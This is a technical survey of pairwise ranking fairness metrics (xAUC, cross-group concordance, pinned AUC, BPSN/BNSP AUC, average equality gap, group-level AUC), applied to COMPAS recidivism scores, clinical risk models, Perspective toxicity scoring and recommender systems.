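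*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrected the cutoff on screening dates in ProPublica's dataset and found a two-year reoffending rate of 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in the original file. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, because each is calculated only from people with the same outcome. Cross-group AUCs also condition on outcome, so the four values in the table should be about right.

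### The audits of 2019

Kallus and Zhou trained their own logistic regression on the COMPAS data because the COMPAS scores take only ten possible values, which was too coarse for their analysis. Their model used 402 input variables, including age and number of prior arrests. They fitted it to 70% of the records, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

They describe the outcome as violent recidivism, but it was probably any new offence. They had 6,167 records, which is close to the 6,172 in ProPublica's file on reoffending of any kind and far more than the 4,020 in its file on violent reoffending.

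They ran the same test on three other datasets. Framingham is a long-running study of heart disease with 4,658 records, and the positive cases are people who developed coronary heart disease within ten years. The German credit dataset has 1,000 borrowers, and the positive cases did not default. The Adult dataset has 30,162 people, and the positive cases earned more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset | Groups a / b | AUC within a | AUC within b | xAUC(a,b) | xAUC(b,a) | Gap |
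|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Black / White | 0.737 | 0.701 | 0.604 | 0.813 | −0.209 |
| Framingham | Men / women | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.795 | 0.737 | +0.058 |
| German credit | Under 25 / 25 and over | 0.726 | 0.788 | 0.708 | 0.802 | −0.094 |
| Adult | Black / White | 0.923 | 0.898 | 0.865 | 0.944 | −0.079 |

On the COMPAS data, the model ranks a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a White defendant who did about 40% of the time, but it ranks a White defendant who did not reoffend above a Black defendant who did only about 19% of the time. An audit of within-group AUCs would miss this gap, because it would suggest that the model works slightly better for Black defendants. The model is also well calibrated in each group.

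The standard errors of the two COMPAS xAUCs are 0.023 and 0.018. No defendant counts in both, because each xAUC uses one group's positive cases and the other group's negative cases. If the errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of about 0.03, which puts it roughly seven standard errors from zero. The Adult gap is smaller but also about seven standard errors from zero, because the dataset is large. The German credit gap looks larger than the Adult gap, but its standard error is almost 0.06, so 1,000 borrowers are too few to say much about it. In the Framingham data, the within-group AUCs are identical to three decimal places, and the xAUC gap is a little over two standard errors from zero.

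To test whether these gaps came from using a simple model that wasn't trained to rank, Kallus and Zhou repeated the tests with RankBoost, an algorithm that learns a ranking directly by combining many weak rules, and calibrated its scores afterwards. The COMPAS gap grew slightly, with xAUCs of 0.599 and 0.827, and the other three gaps changed by 0.02 or less, so training for overall AUC did not remove the gaps.

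### Who is misranked

The gap may arise because Black defendants who don't reoffend score too low, White defendants who do reoffend score too high, or both. To separate these causes, Kallus and Zhou defined two variants. One compares the positive cases of a single group with all negative cases, and the other compares all positive cases with the negative cases of a single group.

On the COMPAS data, the model ranked Black non-reoffenders as less risky than a random reoffender 69.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for White non-reoffenders, a gap of 8.3 points. It ranked Black reoffenders as riskier than a random non-reoffender 76.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for White reoffenders, a gap of 12.5 points. Kallus and Zhou conclude that the disparity comes more from ranking White reoffenders too low in risk than from how the model ranks non-reoffenders. The Adult data show a similar pattern,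 with the larger gap coming from low-income White people whom the model ranks too high. The Framingham and German credit data show no clear imbalance of this kind.

These pooled figures are weighted averages of two cells of the pair matrix, so they depend on the mix of groups as well as on the scores. The 0.766 averages the within-group AUC of 0.737 and the cross-group value of 0.813, which implies that about 38% of the non-reoffenders were White. In ProPublica's tables, White defendants are 38% of all non-reoffenders but 45% of Black and White non-reoffenders. Kallus and Zhou's "Black" group therefore seems to include everyone who is not White, which would also explain why they had 6,167 records when ProPublica's file contains only 5,278 Black and White defendants.

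An xAUC can also hide large variation between people. For each negative case in $b$, Kallus and Zhou compute the share of $a$'s positive cases who rank higher, and xAUC$(a,b)$ is the average of these shares. In the emergency room, both of A's positive cases outrank the patient from B who scored 2, but only one outranks the patient from B who scored 5. The shares are 1 and 0.5, which average 0.75.

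An xAUC of 0.6 could mean that every negative case is misranked against 40% of the positive cases, or that 40% of the negative cases are misranked against every positive case and the rest against none. The COMPAS results fall between these two patterns, with misranking rates for individual cases that vary widely and reach both extremes. In the split that Kallus and Zhou plotted, 15 White reoffenders ranked above nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend. They suggest using such cases to decide where a model needs work.

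### Is a gap unfair?

xAUC compares a random person from each group, given their outcomes, so it does not account for how common the outcome is in each group. Kallus and Zhou note that when base rates differ, calling an xAUC gap unfair assumes "equipoise". In recidivism prediction, this means that a random non-reoffender from one race should face the same risk of being misranked as a random non-reoffender from the other, even if reoffending rates differ.

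In ProPublica's counts, the two directions differ much more in error rate than in total errors. The 1,795 Black non-reoffenders and 966 White reoffenders form about 1.73 million pairs, and the two-value COMPAS rating misranks 46% of them, or about 803,000, counting ties as half. The 1,488 White non-reoffenders and 1,901 Black reoffenders form 2.83 million pairs, and the rating misranks 26% of them, or about 728,000. A Black non-reoffender therefore runs nearly twice the risk of being misranked that a White non-reoffender does. The totals are approximate because they depend on the reoffending rates, which the flaw in the dataset inflates. People who care about the risk to an individual defendant will look at the percentages.

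The three NeurIPS reviewers of Kallus and Zhou's paper disagreed about its value. The most critical one did not know what to do after finding an xAUC gap. If the gap measures misranking, the obvious response is to correct the ranking, but Kallus and Zhou advise caution about adjusting scores to close it. The reviewer also pointed out that even the best possible predictor, which gives everyone their true probability, can have a large gap, while a score that consistently overestimates one group's risk can have none.

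The same reviewer preferred an older test, which the American Psychological Association has recommended since at least 2003. The test fits a curve of outcomes against scores for each group and treats a difference in slope or intercept as evidence of bias. The reviewer asked which result to believe on COMPAS, where this test finds no bias but xAUC suggests some.

Another reviewer argued strongly for acceptance, saying that the paper clarifies the COMPAS debate and extends to rankings the established idea that scores should not depend on group once the outcome is known. The reviewer thought it unreasonable to expect a paper on measurement to settle how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, since that depends on the context and is more a question of politics and philosophy than of machine learning.

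A model that handles one group badly can have the same xAUC gap as a model that correctly reflects a difference in risk, so the gap alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Kallus and Zhou present xAUC as a way to diagnose possible problems. They show that rescaling one group's scores can nearly close the gap, but mainly to illustrate how much distortion this takes.

Medical researchers have since adopted xAUC, usually arguing that hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to help first. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 9 million observations of 1.3 million patients in Ontario to predict who would remain in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. The model had an AUC of 0.82. They used within-group AUC, xAUC and calibration error to compare women with men, rural with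 urban patients, and people in the areas with the most residential instability with everyone else. They judged the model's fairness acceptable on both ranking measures, within-group AUC and xAUC.

Terminology varies between papers. The scoping review *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* abbreviates the measure as xAUROC. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* reports a "cross-group C-index" with one value per racial group, such as 0.678 for Black patients, whereas xAUC has one value per ordered pair of groups.

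### Predicting when something happens

Many medical models predict how long it will be until an event, such as a stroke or death. Researchers usually evaluate them with the concordance index, which is the probability that, of two people, the one who has the event earlier has the higher risk score. In June 2026 a team at Duke University published *Towards Fair Predictions*, which splits this index by group in the way Kallus and Zhou split AUC. The group-conditional concordance index is

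$$\mathrm{xCI}_{a,b}=\Pr(R^a>R^b\mid T^a<T^b),$$

where $R^a$ and $T^a$ are the risk score and event time of a random person from $a$, and $R^b$ and $T^b$ are those of a random person from $b$. It is the probability that the model ranks two people correctly when the one from $a$ has the event first. If $a$ and $b$ are the same group, it is the ordinary concordance index within that group.

Censoring complicates the comparison. Studies end and patients move away, so for many people researchers know only that the event had not happened by a certain date. Suppose one patient has a stroke in year 3. If another leaves the study in year 5 without having had one, the first patient's stroke came earlier and the pair is usable. If the other patient leaves in year 2, nobody knows who had a stroke first, and the pair is excluded. Pairs in which neither patient has an observed stroke are also excluded.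 Unlike in AUC, the same person can be the later member of one pair and the earlier member of another. For example, someone who has a stroke in year 6 is the later member when paired with the patient from year 3, and the earlier member when paired with somebody who stays well until year 8.

Like AUC, the overall concordance index is a weighted average of its values in the group-by-group cells. Each cell's weight is its share of the usable pairs. Pairs in which the person from the longer-lived group dies first are rare, so they have little weight.

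The usable pairs are not a random sample of all pairs, because early events are more likely to occur while both people are still under observation. The Duke team corrects for this with weights. Suppose that 80% of group A and 50% of group B are still under observation at year 5. A cross-group pair whose first event happens at year 5 then has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 chance of being usable, so each usable pair of this kind counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times. The team estimates the percentages separately for each group, since one group may leave the study faster than the other. It also ignores events after a chosen time, because the weights become unstable when few people remain. The method assumes that, within each group, leaving the study is unrelated to a person's risk score and to when the event would happen.

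### Raising one group's scores

*Towards Fair Predictions* also examines what happens when a model raises the predicted risk of everyone in group A by the same amount. Comparisons within each group don't change, but everyone in A moves up relative to everyone in B. This can only help in pairs where the person from A has the event first, and can only hurt in pairs where the person from B does, so $\mathrm{xCI}_{a,b}$ goes up and $\mathrm{xCI}_{b,a}$ goes down.

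In the example of the eight emergency patients, raising A's scores can improve one cell without worsening the other. Adding 1.5 to all of A's scores corrects the one misranked pair and misranks no others, so every cell becomes 1. Adding 5 raises A's negative cases to 6 and 8, so B's positive case at 7 ranks below one of them, and the gap is 0.25 in A's favour. Normally distributed scores always overlap, so every increase improves one cell and worsens the other.

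The Duke team derived a formula for this trade-off in a model where the logarithm of survival time depends on group, one other variable and random noise. In simulations with 500 people per run and 50 runs per setting, the results followed the formula closely. As printed, the model gives higher risk scores to people who survive longer, which puts its within-group values below one half, and the derivation treats a slightly skewed distribution as normal. Neither flaw affects the direction of the trade-off.

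### xCI on medical data

The team then applied xCI to three medical problems. The first was predicting death among 7,874 residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota, aged 50 or over, from variables that included two blood proteins, the kappa and lambda free light chains. The second was predicting stroke within ten years, using data from three large American cohort studies to compare Black and White participants. The third was predicting cardiovascular risk with PREVENT, the American Heart Association's published equations, in about 20,000 patients from Truveta, a database of US health records. In the table, $a$ is the group named first, and the gap is $\mathrm{xCI}_{a,b}-\mathrm{xCI}_{b,a}$.

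| Prediction and model | Groups a / b | Within a | Within b | a has event first | b has event first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Cox model with sex | Men / women | 0.598 | 0.668 | 0.805 | 0.426 | 0.378 |
| Death, Cox model without sex | Men / women | 0.601 | 0.669 | 0.641 | 0.628 | 0.013 |
| Death, without sex, altered proteins | Men / women | 0.596 | 0.666 | 0.775 | 0.465 | 0.310 |
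| Stroke, Cox model | Black / White | 0.718 | 0.754 | 0.835 | 0.622 | 0.213 |
| PREVENT, all cardiovascular disease | Men / women | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.755 | 0.060 |
| PREVENT, artery disease | Men / women | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.792 | 0.700 | 0.092 |
| PREVENT, heart failure | Men / women | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.862 | 0.823 | 0.039 |

The Cox model, a standard method for survival data, ranked men above women so often that it did worse than chance on male-female pairs in which the woman died first. Leaving out sex almost eliminated the gap without lowering the within-group scores. To test whether this fix is reliable, the researchers raised every woman's kappa value by 1 and lowered her lambda value by 1, so that the blood proteins carried information about sex. The model without sex then had a gap of 0.310. The model that included sex barely changed, presumably because its sex term could absorb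 a constant shift in women's values.

All three types of model tested on stroke prediction had large xAUC gaps, between 0.176 and 0.227. The weakest model, an accelerated failure time model, ranked 57% of pairs correctly when the White participant had the stroke first and 75% when the Black participant did. If doctors used these scores to allocate preventive care, the errors would favour Black patients. On COMPAS, the errors disadvantaged Black defendants, because a high predicted risk there harms the person who receives it.

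PREVENT ranks pairs of women more accurately than pairs of men, but its cross-group rankings favour men. A man who needs priority over a woman is more likely to get it than a woman who needs priority over a man. The paper describes these gaps as modest. In artery disease, the model ranks about 80% of pairs correctly if the person who stays well longer is a woman (0.801 and 0.792) and about 70% if that person is a man (0.698 and 0.700). The sex of the person who has the event first makes almost no difference. The same is true of heart failure, and nearly true of cardiovascular disease as a whole. So the gaps seem to come from men who stay well but have high scores.

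A correct ranking can benefit both people in a pair. In the paper's example of a model that decides who should have a colonoscopy, ranking a patient from $a$ correctly ahead of one from $b$ helps the first patient get treatment and spares the second an unnecessary procedure. The paper therefore suggests measuring a group's benefit as a weighted sum, $U(a)=\alpha\,\mathrm{xCI}_{a,b}+\beta\,\mathrm{xCI}_{b,a}$, with weights that reflect how much each kind of correct ranking matters to that group. If the two weights are equal, both groups get the same benefit however large the gap is, so any judgment of fairness based on this measure depends on the choice of weights.

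With more than two groups, the number of comparisons grows quickly. Four groups give 72 differences between xCIs, counting within-group and cross-group differences separately. *Towards Fair Predictions* proposes reporting the smallest xCI in the matrix, which identifies the worst-served kind of pair but gives no information about the others. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), published two months later by the same Duke group, argues that a full matrix of $k^2$ values for $k$ groups is too unwieldy for choosing between models and proposes a single number for each group instead.

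## Comparing one group with everyone else

With ten groups, the pair matrix has 100 cells, so an analyst choosing between five models would have 500 AUCs to read. Several researchers have therefore proposed measures that compare each group with everyone else combined, which takes only a few numbers per group. The earliest came from 2018 work on filters for online comments, and Wang and colleagues published the most recent in August 2026.

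### Pinned AUC

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built the Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity. The positive cases are toxic comments, meaning those rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. A comment belongs to a group if it mentions that group, whoever wrote it, so one comment can belong to several groups or to none. The first version of the model gave high toxicity scores to harmless comments containing words such as "gay", because many of the training comments with those words were abusive.

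Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw proposed pinned AUC in 2018 to measure this problem. For each group, an analyst draws a sample of comments that mention the group, adds a random sample of the same size from the whole dataset, and computes an ordinary AUC on the mixture. If harmless comments about the group score as high as toxic comments about other subjects, the AUC falls. Drawing half the mixture from the group's comments keeps other comments from greatly outnumbering them when the group is small.

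In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the same team, joined by Daniel Borkan, advised people to stop using pinned AUC on ordinary data. They took a test set of 77,000 artificial sentences, built from templates around 50 identity terms, in which half the sentences for each term were toxic. They then deleted half of the non-toxic sentences containing "gay", which raised the toxic share for that word from 50% to 66%. This made the first version of Perspective look fairer, raising its pinned AUC for "gay" from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model and its bias had not changed.

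Like overall AUC, pinned AUC weights each kind of pair by its share of all pairs, and the deletion changed those shares. The team published the AUCs for three of the four kinds of pair, for the same model and sentences, in a companion paper, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. If the fourth, the AUC among all the other sentences, is assumed to be 0.95, the weights reproduce the rise:

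| Toxic sentence | Non-toxic sentence | AUC | Weight, original set | Weight, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | "gay" | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| "gay" | other | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| other | "gay" | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| other | other | 0.95 (assumed) | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **0.875** | **0.909** |

The model ranks only one kind of pair badly, and the deletion cut the weight of those pairs by about a third. In real comments, the proportion of toxic examples varies a lot between groups, so pinned AUCs for two groups can differ even when the model treats the groups alike.

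Pinned AUC also does not show which group the errors hurt. In a large population with the same scores as the eight emergency patients, the pinned sample for group A is three quarters A and one quarter B. The only cell with errors, which compares A's positive cases with B's negative cases, therefore has a weight of ¾ × ¼ = 3/16. The pinned sample for B is three quarters B, which gives that cell the same weight. Pinned AUC is 1 − 0.25 × 3/16 = 0.953 for both groups.

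### Three AUCs per group

The remedy in *Nuanced Metrics* is to report the parts separately. The paper calls the group under study the subgroup and everyone else the background, and it defines three AUCs:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares the subgroup's positive cases with its own negative cases. It is the within-group AUC under another name.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares the background's positive cases with the subgroup's negative cases. It is low when the subgroup's negative cases score too high, which leads to false positives.
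- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares the subgroup's positive cases with the background's negative cases. It is low when the subgroup's positive cases score too low, which leads to false negatives.

Each of these conditions on both group and outcome, so deleting half the harmless sentences about "gay" at random would leave all three the same on average. Among the eight emergency patients they are:

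| Group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The single misranked pair appears twice, once as a positive case from A that scores too low and once as a negative case from B that scores too high. With two groups, A's BNSP AUC is xAUC(A,B) and A's BPSN AUC is xAUC(B,A), so the difference between them is the xAUC gap. Reporting three numbers per group gives nine numbers for three groups, as many as the full matrix has. With four or more groups, it gives fewer numbers than the matrix, for example 30 instead of 100 for ten groups.

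### The average equality gap

A group's scores can be too high without causing any misranked pairs. If every comment about a group scores slightly higher than a similar comment about something else, but harmless comments still score below toxic ones, all three AUCs stay near 1. Borkan and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares people who have the same outcome. The positive average equality gap, or positive AEG, is

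$$\text{Positive AEG}=\tfrac12-\Pr(S_{\text{background}}>S_{\text{subgroup}}\mid\text{both positive}),$$

and the negative AEG is the same quantity for negative cases. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5. A value of 0.5 means that the subgroup's cases always score higher than the background's cases with the same outcome, and −0.5 means that they always score lower. For group A in the emergency room, the positive AEG is −0.5, because both of B's positive cases outscore both of A's. The negative AEG is −0.25, because B's negative cases outscore A's in three pairs out of four.

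The name comes from the equality gap, which is the difference between two groups' true positive rates at one cutoff. If that difference is zero at every cutoff, the positive AEG is also zero. But a zero AEG guarantees only that the rates match at some cutoff between the extremes. The paper also defines the measure as an area between two curves and calls the two definitions equivalent, but the second has the opposite sign. The formula above matches the paper's results.

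To find out which problems each measure detects, Borkan and colleagues simulated several ways in which a subgroup's scores might differ from the background's:

| Subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN | BNSP | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much higher, with more positive cases | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
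| Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Positive and negative cases poorly separated | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
| More spread out, no overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

A large upward shift in the group's scores lowers BPSN AUC, and a large downward shift lowers BNSP AUC. Only the AEGs change clearly after a small shift, but whether that shift matters depends on how the scores are used. If a website removes every comment above a cutoff that lies between the harmless and toxic comments of both groups, a small shift doesn't affect which comments are removed. If it sorts comments by score for human moderators, a small upward shift means they see harmless comments about the group sooner than other harmless comments. Poor separation within the group lowers the subgroup AUC and pushes the two AEGs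 in opposite directions. None of these measures detects a wider spread in the group's scores if the scores of positive and negative cases don't overlap, although a cutoff placed among the positive cases would then miss a different share of them in each group.

The AEGs also reach their limits quickly. Once every positive case in the subgroup outscores every positive case in the background, the positive AEG is 0.5 and can't rise further, while BPSN AUC keeps falling as the shift grows.

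### What the measures found in toxicity models

Borkan and colleagues then compared two versions of Perspective, TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6. To build the later version, Jigsaw had added training comments that evened out the share of toxic examples for words with a large imbalance. These are some of the results on the artificial sentences:

| Word in the sentence | BPSN, @1 | BPSN, @6 | Negative AEG, @1 | Negative AEG, @6 |
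|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

The first version of the model usually scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence about another group. The subgroup AUC for that word was 0.98, so someone auditing only within-group AUCs would have found almost nothing wrong. The model could distinguish toxic from harmless sentences containing the word, but it scored all of them too high.

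The extra training data removed most of the misranking. The negative AEGs barely changed, and those for "bisexual" and "black" rose, so harmless sentences with these words still scored higher than other harmless sentences. The error for "straight" was the opposite. Its BNSP AUC was 0.94 in the first version because some toxic sentences containing the word scored below harmless sentences about other groups.

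Template sentences are simple, so the team also wanted results on real comments. It paid people to label 1.8 million comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities they mentioned, so that "same-sex marriage" would count as mentioning an identity even though it contains none of the listed words. About 8% of all the comments were toxic, compared with 14% of those mentioning women and 28% of those mentioning gay people, an imbalance of the kind that distorts pinned AUC. Jigsaw later used the three AUCs in the scoring rule for a public competition.

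Both models did worse on the real comments than on the artificial ones. Subgroup and BPSN AUCs were mostly low and BNSP AUCs mostly high, which means the models tended to score comments mentioning a group as too toxic. This bias was greatest for comments mentioning Black, gay and Jewish people, and least for those mentioning men, Christians and Asian people. On comments of under 100 characters, the later version was better for most groups. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless training comments. Across comments of all lengths, the results changed much less, perhaps because the added data were mainly short comments, where the bias had been worst.

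All these results assume that the labels are right. If the people labelling comments also tended to see harmless remarks about gay people as toxic, the measures would count the model's agreement with them as accuracy.

### One name, several calculations

Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020), in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions*, credit Borkan's team with a condition called "BNSP AUC fairness", but their version compares a group's positive cases with all negative cases, including the group's own. On the eight patients, A's positive cases (4 and 6) win seven of their eight comparisons with the negative cases of both groups, so the pooled value is 7/8 = 0.875. The original BNSP AUC leaves out A's negative cases and gives 0.75. For B, both versions give 1.

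This is the pooled comparison that Kallus and Zhou made on the COMPAS data, and its value depends on the mix of groups. If A supplied 90% of the negative cases instead of half, with the same scores, the pooled value would rise to 0.975, while the original would still be 0.75. A paper that reports "BNSP AUC" therefore needs to state whether the negative cases come from the background only.

The definition of the background also varies. Intel published code for the three AUCs on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The code keeps the original, unpooled form but skips comments that mention no group. The background for "Islam", for example, consists only of comments about other groups. If a model also inflates the scores of toxic comments about those groups, the BPSN AUC for "Islam" will be higher than it would be against all other comments, and the bias will look smaller.

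Medical researchers have used the same quantities under yet another name. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, extended xAUC to several groups for a study of how fairness penalties affect clinical models. For group $k$ they defined

$$\mathrm{xAUC}^1_k=\Pr(S_1>S_0\mid A_1=k,\ A_0\neq k),\qquad \mathrm{xAUC}^0_k=\Pr(S_1>S_0\mid A_1\neq k,\ A_0=k),$$

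where $S_1$ and $A_1$ are the score and group of a random positive case, and $S_0$ and $A_0$ are those of a random negative case. Apart from the treatment of ties, $\mathrm{xAUC}^1_k$ is the BNSP AUC and $\mathrm{xAUC}^0_k$ is the BPSN AUC.

Combining everyone outside the group can hide errors that run in opposite directions. In the three-group score that Movahhedrad and colleagues constructed, everyone in group 2 scores higher than everyone in group 1 and lower than everyone in group 3. If the groups are equally large, group 2's BPSN and BNSP AUCs are both 0.5 and both its AEGs are zero, as if the model ranked group 2 against outsiders at random. Only the cells of the full matrix show the opposing errors.

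### Group-level AUC

Wang and colleagues go further and give each group a single number. Their group-level AUC, or gAUC, counts every positive-negative pair that has at least one member in the group:

$$\mathrm{gAUC}(a)=\Pr(S_1>S_0\mid A_1=a\ \text{or}\ A_0=a).$$

The group-level concordance index (gCI) does the same for pairs in which one person has the event before the other, as in the xCI. *Development and evaluation of cardiovascular disease risk prediction models*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, uses a similar measure called the concordance fraction, because a concordance index restricted to a subgroup leaves out comparisons with people outside it.

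In the pair matrix, gAUC covers the group's row and its column. It is the average of the three AUCs that Borkan's team kept separate, weighted by numbers of pairs. If the group has $P_a$ of the $P$ positive cases and $N_a$ of the $N$ negative cases, then

$$\mathrm{gAUC}(a)=\frac{P_aN_a\,\mathrm{Sub}+P_a(N-N_a)\,\mathrm{BNSP}+(P-P_a)N_a\,\mathrm{BPSN}}{P_aN+PN_a-P_aN_a},$$

where Sub is the subgroup AUC. Pinned AUC averages the same three values with the background's own AUC. gAUC drops that last part, so a model's accuracy on other people can't cover up its errors on the group, but it keeps the sensitivity to class balance that led Jigsaw's researchers to abandon pinned AUC.

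It also gives up direction. For group A in the emergency room there are four pairs within A, four that compare A's positive cases with B's negative cases, and four that compare B's positive cases with A's negative cases. The model ranks 11 of the 12 correctly. For group B, the four pairs within B replace the four within A, and the eight cross-group pairs are the same eight. The model again ranks 11 of 12 correctly:

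$$\mathrm{gAUC}(A)=\frac{4+3+4}{12}=\frac{11}{12},\qquad \mathrm{gAUC}(B)=\frac{4+4+3}{12}=\frac{11}{12}.$$

With two groups, every cross-group pair counts toward both gAUCs, so the gAUCs can differ only if the groups differ in within-group AUC or in number of within-group pairs. Adding 5 to all of A's scores reverses the xAUC gap but leaves both gAUCs at 11/12.

Changing the class balance can make the wrong group look worse off. If there are two copies of each of A's positive cases, two pairs are misranked, and in both a patient from A waits behind a patient from B. Group A now has 18 of its 20 pairs ranked correctly, for a gAUC of 0.9, and group B has 14 of 16, for a gAUC of 0.875. Anyone who assumes the group with the lower gAUC is disadvantaged would wrongly pick B.

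Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gAUC ignores which member of a pair belongs to the group, and consider this part of its simplicity. They also say it should not replace more detailed analysis of errors by group. When there are many groups, gAUC can still help identify one whose pairs the model often misranks, but an analyst then needs the BPSN and BNSP AUCs to see whether the model ranks the group's members too high or too low relative to everyone else.

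### The test on PREVENT

Wang and colleagues tried the new measures on PREVENT, the heart-risk equations that *Towards Fair Predictions* had tested on men and women, which do not include race. They applied the equation for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which covers conditions caused by narrowed arteries, to records from Truveta. Of 554,675 people, 9,858 (1.8%) developed the disease during follow-up. The results come from a test set of 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 developed it.

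The concordance analysis used the time until the event and allowed for people whose follow-up ended early. The AUC analysis used only whether the event had happened. It counted everyone without a recorded event as a negative case, although follow-up averaged 7.1 years and the equation predicts ten-year risk.

| Group | Within-group concordance | gCI | Within-group AUC | gAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
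| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

The paper emphasises how much group-level measures reveal that within-group measures miss. Within-group concordance is 0.787 for people with private insurance, 0.104 higher than for people with public insurance. The gap is larger on gCI, at 0.186, with privately insured people scoring 0.816. Among racial groups, within-group values are almost identical, but gCI is about 0.07 higher for Asian people than for Black or White people.

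However, the two group-level measures give opposite results for some groups. The model ranks Hispanic people better than non-Hispanic people on gCI (0.841 to 0.775) but worse on gAUC (0.710 to 0.785). The same reversal occurs between Asian people and the other two racial groups. The two within-group measures differ by no more than 0.02 for any group in the table, so the different treatment of time and follow-up can't easily explain gaps of 0.13 between gCI and gAUC. The main text describes the gAUC results as a "related but not identical pattern" and gives no reason for the reversal. According to the main text, the appendix covers the measures' mathematical properties, including their relationship to xAUC and the effect of unequal group sizes.

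The ethnicity figures are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. If there were only two groups, Hispanic and non-Hispanic, each group's gAUC would lie between its within-group AUC and one shared value, the average over all cross-group pairs. The Hispanic gAUC of 0.710 is below the within-group value of 0.781, so the shared value could be at most 0.710. The non-Hispanic gAUC of 0.785 is above the within-group value of 0.777, so the shared value would have to be at least 0.785, which is a contradiction. The gCI figures produce the same contradiction in reverse. The test set also includes 16,409 people with no recorded ethnicity. Pairs involving them could in principle explain the contradiction, but the model would have to rank those pairs very well on one measure and badly on the other.

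A simpler explanation that fits the numbers is that the published gAUC counts only pairs in which the positive case belongs to the group, and the published gCI counts only pairs in which the person who stays well for longer belongs to the group. A group with low scores would then have a low gAUC, because its positive cases rank too low, and a high gCI, because its healthy members correctly rank low. Hispanic and Asian people show this pattern. People with public insurance show the opposite pattern, and they would tend to have high scores because public insurance in the United States covers most people over 65.

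The idea can be checked with the ethnicity figures, leaving out people with no recorded ethnicity and assuming that Hispanic people make up the same share (12%) of those with and without the disease. The non-Hispanic gAUC implies that the model ranks a non-Hispanic person with the disease above a Hispanic person without it 84% of the time, and the Hispanic gCI implies 85%. For the opposite comparison, the Hispanic gAUC implies 70% and the non-Hispanic gCI implies 67%. The two measures roughly agree for both kinds of pair, and both imply a cross-group gap of about 0.15 or more. If this explanation is right, the published gAUC is the pooled version of BNSP AUC that Vogel and colleagues use, and its low values for Hispanic and Asian people mean that the model ranks people in these groups who will develop heart disease too low.

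## Pairwise fairness in recommendation, search and regression

A credit score ranks everyone together, so any two people form a meaningful pair. Search engines and recommender systems rank a separate list for each query or user. A video that one user enjoys does not compete with a video that another user dislikes, so both members of a pair have to come from the same list. With that restriction, the pair matrix applies almost unchanged. In these systems, unfair ranking harms the people behind the ranked items, such as sellers, authors and social network users who post.

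### Clicks, pairs and engagement

*Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies pairwise fairness to a recommender system at Google. Such systems first retrieve candidates from a very large catalogue, then use a ranking model to score them and show the user the top few. The positive cases are the candidates that the user clicks. Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the model ranks a clicked candidate above an unclicked one from the same list.

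Comparing this accuracy between two groups of clicked items can hide a serious difference. Suppose groups A and B have three items each. One user clicks A1 in the ranking A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3, and another clicks B1 in the ranking A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. Each clicked item ranks above two of the other five. But A1 ranks above two of B's three items and below both other items in its own group, while B1 ranks above both other items in its own group and below all of A's. The team therefore defines intra-group accuracy, for pairs from the same group, and inter-group accuracy, for pairs from different groups.

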